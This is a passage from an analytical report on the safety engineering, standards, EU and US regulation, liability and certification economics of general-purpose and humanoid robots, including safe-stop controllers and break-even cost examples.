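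Learned simulators might supply many more trials. A video model such as the one inside DreamZero can generate what the robot's cameras would record after a movement, so testers could run thousands of trials with boiling water and children without endangering anybody. But the simulator makes mistakes too, as DreamZero's video model did. If it always shows the pan staying upright, the robot will pass every test. This is worse if the robot's model and the simulator learned from the same data, because both may then be wrong about the same things. For now, learned simulators are better for finding failures, which testers can try to reproduce on a real robot, than for showing that there are none.

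### A robot that needs power to stand

All these safeguards assume that the robot can stop safely. A factory arm is bolted to the floor, so its controller can brake it and cut the power. A two-legged robot needs its motors to balance, so cutting the power makes it fall, perhaps onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

Agility found this out with an earlier version of its humanoid, Digit. The safety controller was outside the robot, and Digit would fall over if communication between them failed. The company then added an onboard controller and a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains. Agility still didn't consider this enough, and kept all its deployed humanoids behind barriers.

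Agility's fifth-generation robot is meant to change that. The company unveiled it in September 2026 as a humanoid that can work safely close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Agility's own explanation is more cautious, describing a robot that will share a space with people "at a safe distance", which falls well short of handing them objects.

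A controlled stop doesn't always work, because a robot in the middle of a fast turn may be unable to recover. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to estimate whether a humanoid could stop safely at any given moment. They simulated emergency stops from many points in a task and recorded which ones ended with the robot standing firmly, its arms raised beside its body. The monitor can also trigger a stop before the robot gets into a position it can't recover from. But Sun and colleagues limited it to a known task and environment. Raising both arms would also be dangerous if the robot were carrying a pan of boiling water.

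Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, tried to build a stopping controller that isn't limited to one task. They trained it once for the Unitree G1 humanoid, without giving it any information about what the robot had been doing. In simulation, they started the robot from 179,650 positions taken from recordings of human movement. It stopped without falling in 96.4% of them and fell in the other 6,391. The controller worked more than 94% of the time at speeds below 2 metres a second, but became unreliable at 2 to 3 metres a second, about the pace of a jog.

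The researchers also trained a monitor that lets the robot go limp if a standing stop looks impossible. In one simulated test, it wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that ended in failure, or 3.9%. Keeping the rate that low meant also rejecting about 10% of the stops that would have succeeded. On unfamiliar movements, each of the monitor's two estimates, used alone, missed 14% to 15% of failures when set to accept 95% of good stops. These are good results for a hard problem, but a factory would not accept a safety gate that failed to stop a robot arm 4% of the time.

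The simulator also underestimated failures. On easier movements, the simulated robot failed in 9 of 510 attempts (about 2%), while the real one failed in 3% to 10%. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to sensing errors, contact with the ground and delays. The real robot's failure rates are fairly rough because they inferred failures from the monitor's readings instead of recording the robot's position.

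A robot is harder to stop safely when it is holding something. GAO warns that a robot could kill someone if it fails while holding a heavy object, so it should never hold a large object in a way that would let the object fall if the power went off. Robotics researchers told GAO that the field currently pays more attention to performance than to this problem.

The standards don't yet cover such machines. Most are written for robots that are fixed in place or stable when standing still, according to IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional body. A new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, whose staff are helping to write it, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*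 that work started in July 2025 and should take three years. If it stays on schedule, the standard will be ready in mid-2028.

Even the finished standard won't apply to the kitchen robot. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. The integration of finished applications is left to a second part, which a committee still has to write. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer looked at standards, cybersecurity or social questions.

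### What generality does for safety

A general model can also make a robot safer. The welding arm needs a fence because it can't tell a person from a steel beam. A model trained on millions of images might recognise someone lying on the floor, sitting in a wheelchair or wearing a Halloween costume, even if its robot data included no such cases. In the tests by O'Neill and colleagues and by Toyota, broader training helped robots cope with unfamiliar conditions. Neither test measured safety, but a robot that copes better with unfamiliar conditions should have fewer accidents in them.

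When a fleet runs on one model, a correction made for one robot can also be applied to the rest. Suppose a confusing situation comes up once in 10,000 hours of work. A single robot working 20 hours a day would encounter it about every 500 days, but a fleet of 500 would encounter it about once a day. The company could study the first case, correct the model and update every robot before most had encountered the problem. Owners of 500 separately programmed robots would each have to discover it themselves.

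The same arrangement spreads mistakes. If an update introduces a dangerous fault that appears once in 10,000 hours, the fleet will also encounter it about once a day. If the company first tried the update on five robots, the fault would take 100 days on average to appear. A staged release therefore protects people mainly from frequent faults. An operator that discovers a serious fault may have to stop every robot at once, as Waymo did with its freeway rides.

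This applies even more to a model that many companies share, such as those from Physical Intelligence, whose customers use them in kitchens and in a wheel loader. A hospital that depends on robots might reasonably want two suppliers, for the same reason that RAND saw an advantage in having two types of fighter, but it would have to check that the suppliers don't both rent the same model.

### Three ways to build the robot

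A company can keep the robot narrow, put a general model into a product that does only one job, or let the robot accept any request:

| | Narrow robot | General model in a narrow product | Open-ended robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Fenced welding cell | Laundry robot that folds only towels | Kitchen robot that takes any request |
| List of hazards | Engineers can finish it | Nearly as short, but the arm may move in unexpected ways | Never complete |
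| Main protection | A fence and an independent stop | The same, or independent limits on speed and force | Independent limits, plus the model's judgement |
| Evidence from use by 500 robots | Little needed | 300 days with one frozen version, less behind a fence | 6,000 days for each of 20 equal tasks |
| After an update | Repeat a few tests | Repeat the tests for one job | Reconsider every task |

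The towel folder keeps much of the commercial benefit of a general model. Its maker needs less data, and the robot can cope with a crumpled towel in an unexpected place. The assessment stays manageable because the laundry has no boiling pans or toddlers. But something other than the model has to keep the robot to its job. If the only restriction is an instruction to fold nothing but towels, engineers have to allow for the model not following it. A fence or a fixed limit on the arm's reach doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

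A robot that can be given any task can do more for its owner, and for some people, such as a disabled person living alone, that could be worth a good deal of risk. Agility hopes to develop such a robot in stages, moving from factories to shops and hospitals and eventually to homes, with each stage preparing it for the next. The company has a commercial interest in arguing for this order, because it already sells to factories and some of its rivals want to start with homes. The order still makes sense, because mistakes are easier to contain among trained adults. But ten years without an accident in a warehouse wouldn't show what the robot does when a toddler grabs its leg, and Agility itself expects to need much more evidence before it sells to homes.

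## Do certification and liability costs favour narrow robots?

The law decides which company has to produce evidence that a robot is safe, and who pays if the robot still hurts someone. The costs of safety evidence and liability both end up in the robot's price, so they can push buyers towards narrow or general machines, just as tooling and development costs can.

### Four companies and one robot

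Suppose a European laundry installs a towel-folding robot. One company makes the arms, another rents out the model that controls them, and an integrator builds the finished cell. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will govern most of what they have to prove before anyone switches it on:

| Company | What it must do before use | What could make it liable after an injury |
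|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Nothing under machinery law, unless it sells software that performs a safety function | A defect in the model |
| Arm maker | Document the arm's safety and supply assembly instructions | A defect in the arm |
| Integrator | Assess the whole cell, declare that it complies and attach the CE mark | A defect in the finished cell |
| Laundry | Train staff, maintain the cell and use it as instructed | Breaking national workplace law |

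Most of the burden falls on the integrator, which may know the least about the model. It must keep the technical file for ten years, and the authorities can ask for source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. An integrator that rents a model can't inspect it, and the supplier may replace it at short notice. The integrator can negotiate for evidence from the supplier or build safeguards that work whatever the model does. A company like Amazon avoids this negotiation because it makes both the robots and the model. It still counts as the manufacturer, since the regulation also covers machines a company builds for its own use.

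A humanoid sold for any purpose fits these categories badly because it has no specific application. The maker could sell it as partly completed machinery, like a bare arm, and leave the assessment to whoever sets it up for a particular task. That might work in a factory, but a family has no integrator to do the assessment. A household robot might also fall outside the regulation, which excludes many domestic appliances that other product laws cover. A robot vacuum is clearly such an appliance, but it is less clear whether a humanoid that cooks, cleans and lifts people out of bed would count as one.

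### When an outside assessor has to check

Most manufacturers will still be able to declare compliance themselves. The regulation requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, for a few categories, including machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. The assessor checks only those systems, not the rest of the machine.

The towel folder's maker can therefore avoid an outside assessment even if a neural network controls every movement, provided that a fence and a conventional safety controller protect people. The kitchen robot's maker needs an assessment if deciding where to put a hot pan counts as a safety function. This gives manufacturers a financial reason to keep AI out of the protective system, and this is much easier to do in a robot with one job.

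The meaning of "self-evolving" is not settled. Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that the term covers most machine-learning systems, including those that stop learning before sale. Intertek would gain business from this reading. The other reading covers only models that keep learning in use, and would exempt most robots with frozen models. Draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, show that the official guide to the regulation was still unfinished in April.

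Industry associations had asked for these checks to be delayed by at least 24 months, but dropped the request in early 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation had strongly opposed the delay.

The regulation also limits what a self-evolving robot may do, whoever assesses it. The robot's control system must not let it act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and must record the data behind safety decisions and keep them for a year. The regulation doesn't limit how broadly a maker may define the task. But the maker must identify the hazards of everything the definition covers, and any misuse it could reasonably foresee, so a definition as broad as "household chores" would be very expensive to support.

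One requirement is that a machine must not let anything it is holding fall if its power or network connection fails. This is awkward for two-legged robots, which need power to stand.

### What the AI Act now requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was going to apply directly to machinery. An AI system would have been "high-risk" if it was a machine or a safety component of one, and that machine needed an outside assessment. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the act where few provisions apply directly. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

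The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will include requirements on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The original deadline for AI in products was August 2027, so robot makers have gained a year. They will also deal mainly with one law instead of two.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), both ETUC officials, object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. Their example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, with no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The gap is real but smaller than their example suggests, because the Machinery Regulation will require its own checks and logs from January 2027.

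Their other worry, about the definition of a safety component, matters more for general robots. Under the amended AI Act, a system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation or convenience don't count. The kitchen robot's maker could say that its model is meant only to do chores, even though a child's safety depends on where the model puts the pan. If regulators accepted this, the robot could avoid an outside check despite being the kind that most needs one.

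### After an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets out who pays for injuries from defective products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that enter the market after that date. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. The directive treats software as a product, including software that runs on a supplier's computers.

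The old rules let a maker defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. The new rules remove this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A robot maker that lets its model supplier send updates therefore remains responsible for defects those updates introduce.

If a towel-folding robot breaks a worker's arm, the worker can claim against the integrator and against the maker of any defective component, including the model. Where several companies are liable, the worker can recover the full amount from any one of them. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume one once the worker has shown that it is likely.

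Changes by the customer are harder to deal with. A business that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes over the manufacturer's duties, but the Machinery Regulation defines the term narrowly. It covers only changes that the manufacturer didn't plan, that add to the danger, and that require either new guards that alter the safety controls or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong. If the laundry fine-tunes the model and the arm starts moving unpredictably behind its fence, the laundry may not have made a substantial modification. The companies will probably have to settle by contract who bears that risk.

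Liability adds to the cost of each robot. Suppose a general robot causes one more serious injury per million hours than a specialised one, and each injury costs $2 million (both invented figures). Over eight years of single-shift work, or 16,000 hours, that adds $32,000 to the expected cost of each general robot. Adding this to the $40,000 gap in the earlier example would lower the break-even volume from 475 machines to about 264.

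An insurer is also likely to charge more for a robot that has spent only a few thousand hours on a task than for a welding cell with decades of claims history. The robot may be safe, but the insurer doesn't yet have enough data to tell.

### America and China

The United States has no equivalent of the CE mark for factory robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots and doesn't approve them before use. It holds employers responsible for guarding machines and for keeping workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. In 2025 the maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550, far less than a serious injury can cost in court. Injured workers usually receive compensation through their employer's insurance and can't sue the employer, so they sue the robot's maker or integrator under state law. Household robots don't need approval before sale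 either, but their makers must report serious defects and may have to recall them.

A company can therefore offer a new task more cheaply in the United States than in Europe, but it bears more of the risk afterwards. Its insurer or a large customer may demand much the same evidence as a European regulator would.

GAO lists certification and liability for misuse among the issues that general robots raise, but doesn't say who should be liable. It suggests that policymakers could require a person to confirm each step in some work, such as repairing a pipeline. A company could then sell a general robot with less proof that it is safe, but the customer would need people to supervise it. If each minute of work needed five seconds of confirmation (an invented figure), one person could supervise at most 12 robots.

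GAO also suggests shared test facilities, where regulators could try out safeguards and ways of certifying robots. Small companies would benefit most, because they could share costs that large ones can pay alone. European governments may now allow real-world tests of AI in machinery too, under the same omnibus law.

In early 2026, the standards committee of China's industry ministry released a framework for humanoid standards that covers components, complete robots, applications, safety and ethics. The framework is a plan for writing standards and doesn't set up a procedure for approving robots, and most Chinese national standards are voluntary. Common standards could still lower costs by letting makers test a joint or a battery once and use the results in many products.

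### Approval by use

A regulator can approve a flexible machine one use at a time, as happens with medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first cleared Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot for general keyhole surgery in 2000, then for prostate removal in 2001 and gynaecological operations in 2005. For most such clearances, a company has to show that its device is as safe and effective for the stated use as one already on the market.

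This arrangement can suit a platform well. Hospitals have almost 10,000 da Vinci systems, so if clearance for another operation cost $5 million (an invented figure) and covered them all, it would add only about $500 per robot. A competitor with a machine for that one operation would have to pay for its own clearance and then persuade hospitals to buy the machine.

The FDA can also authorise some software changes in advance. Since December 2022, American law has let companies submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. For AI software, the company describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass, and the risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but it can't use the plan to give the device a new purpose.

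The towel folder's maker could work in the same way. Its plan might allow retraining for new towel sizes, provided each version passes a fixed set of tests. Adding ironing would need a new application. European machinery law already has a similar rule, under which a change the manufacturer planned isn't a substantial modification. But for most robots, nobody outside the company would review the plan.

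Approval by use depends on people keeping to the approved uses. American doctors may legally use a cleared device for other purposes, and in 2019 the FDA warned that nobody had established that surgical robots were safe for mastectomies to treat or prevent cancer. Surgeons are trained to judge such risks, but a household robot's owner is not, and the household robot, unlike the da Vinci, chooses its own movements. Approval by use could therefore work in factories, hospitals and laundries, where a trained employer controls how the robot is used, well before it works in homes.

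### Approval in the break-even formula

Approval is another fixed cost of each task, so it belongs in the top line of the formula:

*n* = (specialised development + specialised approval − platform adaptation − platform approval) ÷ (general unit cost − specialised unit cost)

With the earlier figures ($20 million to develop the specialised machine, $1 million to adapt the platform, and a $40,000 difference in unit cost), invented approval costs have these effects:

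| Specialised approval | Platform approval for the same task | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | 475 |
| $1 million | $5 million | 375 |
| $1 million | $5 million, of which $4 million is shared among 20 tasks | 470 |
| $1 million | $20 million | None; the specialised machine is always cheaper |

If a narrow robot and a general platform cost the same to approve, approval doesn't affect the choice between them. It puts the platform at a disadvantage only if the platform costs more to approve, and reusing evidence about shared parts removes nearly all of that disadvantage.

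Approval costs can hurt general robots even when specialised robots face the same costs, because general robots have their advantage in jobs that need few machines. A $1 million approval adds $500 to the cost of each robot for a job that needs 2,000, but $50,000 for a job that needs 20. At that price, the customer may keep employing a person, even though the general robot is still cheaper than the specialised one.

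Each model update repeats the cost of testing. If a company updates its platform's model four times a year and spends $200,000 retesting each of 20 tasks, it pays $16 million a year, compared with $800,000 for a single-task robot updated as often. If $150,000 of each retest covered shared parts and had to be done only once per update, the platform's annual cost would fall to $4.6 million. A change control plan would save money on applications, but the company would still have to do the tests.

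### Who can afford to comply

Real approval costs for a single robot task are hard to find. The best available figures concern new cybersecurity rules for machinery and come from industry associations that want those rules delayed. *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) puts compliance costs at more than €1 million per platform architecture. It also estimates that overlapping laws will cost some manufacturers an extra €5 million across up to 30 machine ranges, and that 70% of this extra cost is generic.

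If a company pays the generic part only once, a manufacturer with 30 ranges would spend about €167,000 on each, while one with a single range would spend about €3.55 million, or 21 times as much. The associations have a reason to estimate high, but the ratio depends only on the generic share of the cost and the number of ranges.

This supports the view that large platform companies can bear such costs best, because they can reuse evidence, employ specialists and survive a lawsuit. The European rules offer small companies some relief. Assessors must consider small companies' needs when setting fees, and a robot maker can agree not to reclaim compensation from a small software supplier, although an injured person can still sue that supplier directly.

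However, a large company that uses one model in many products may face claims over all of them after a single bad update, and its wealth makes it attractive to sue. A specialised manufacturer can buy a separately certified safety controller, just as it can rent a model, and so share those costs with other customers without becoming a platform company.

The opposing view, that approval costs will keep robots narrow, is more convincing for individual products than for companies. Somebody must assess the hazards of each new task, however rich the manufacturer is, and a company that can afford 20 approvals will start with the 20 tasks that earn the most. Intuitive has the money and experience to seek many kinds of approval, and has used them to add operations to a surgical robot rather than unrelated tasks such as cleaning.
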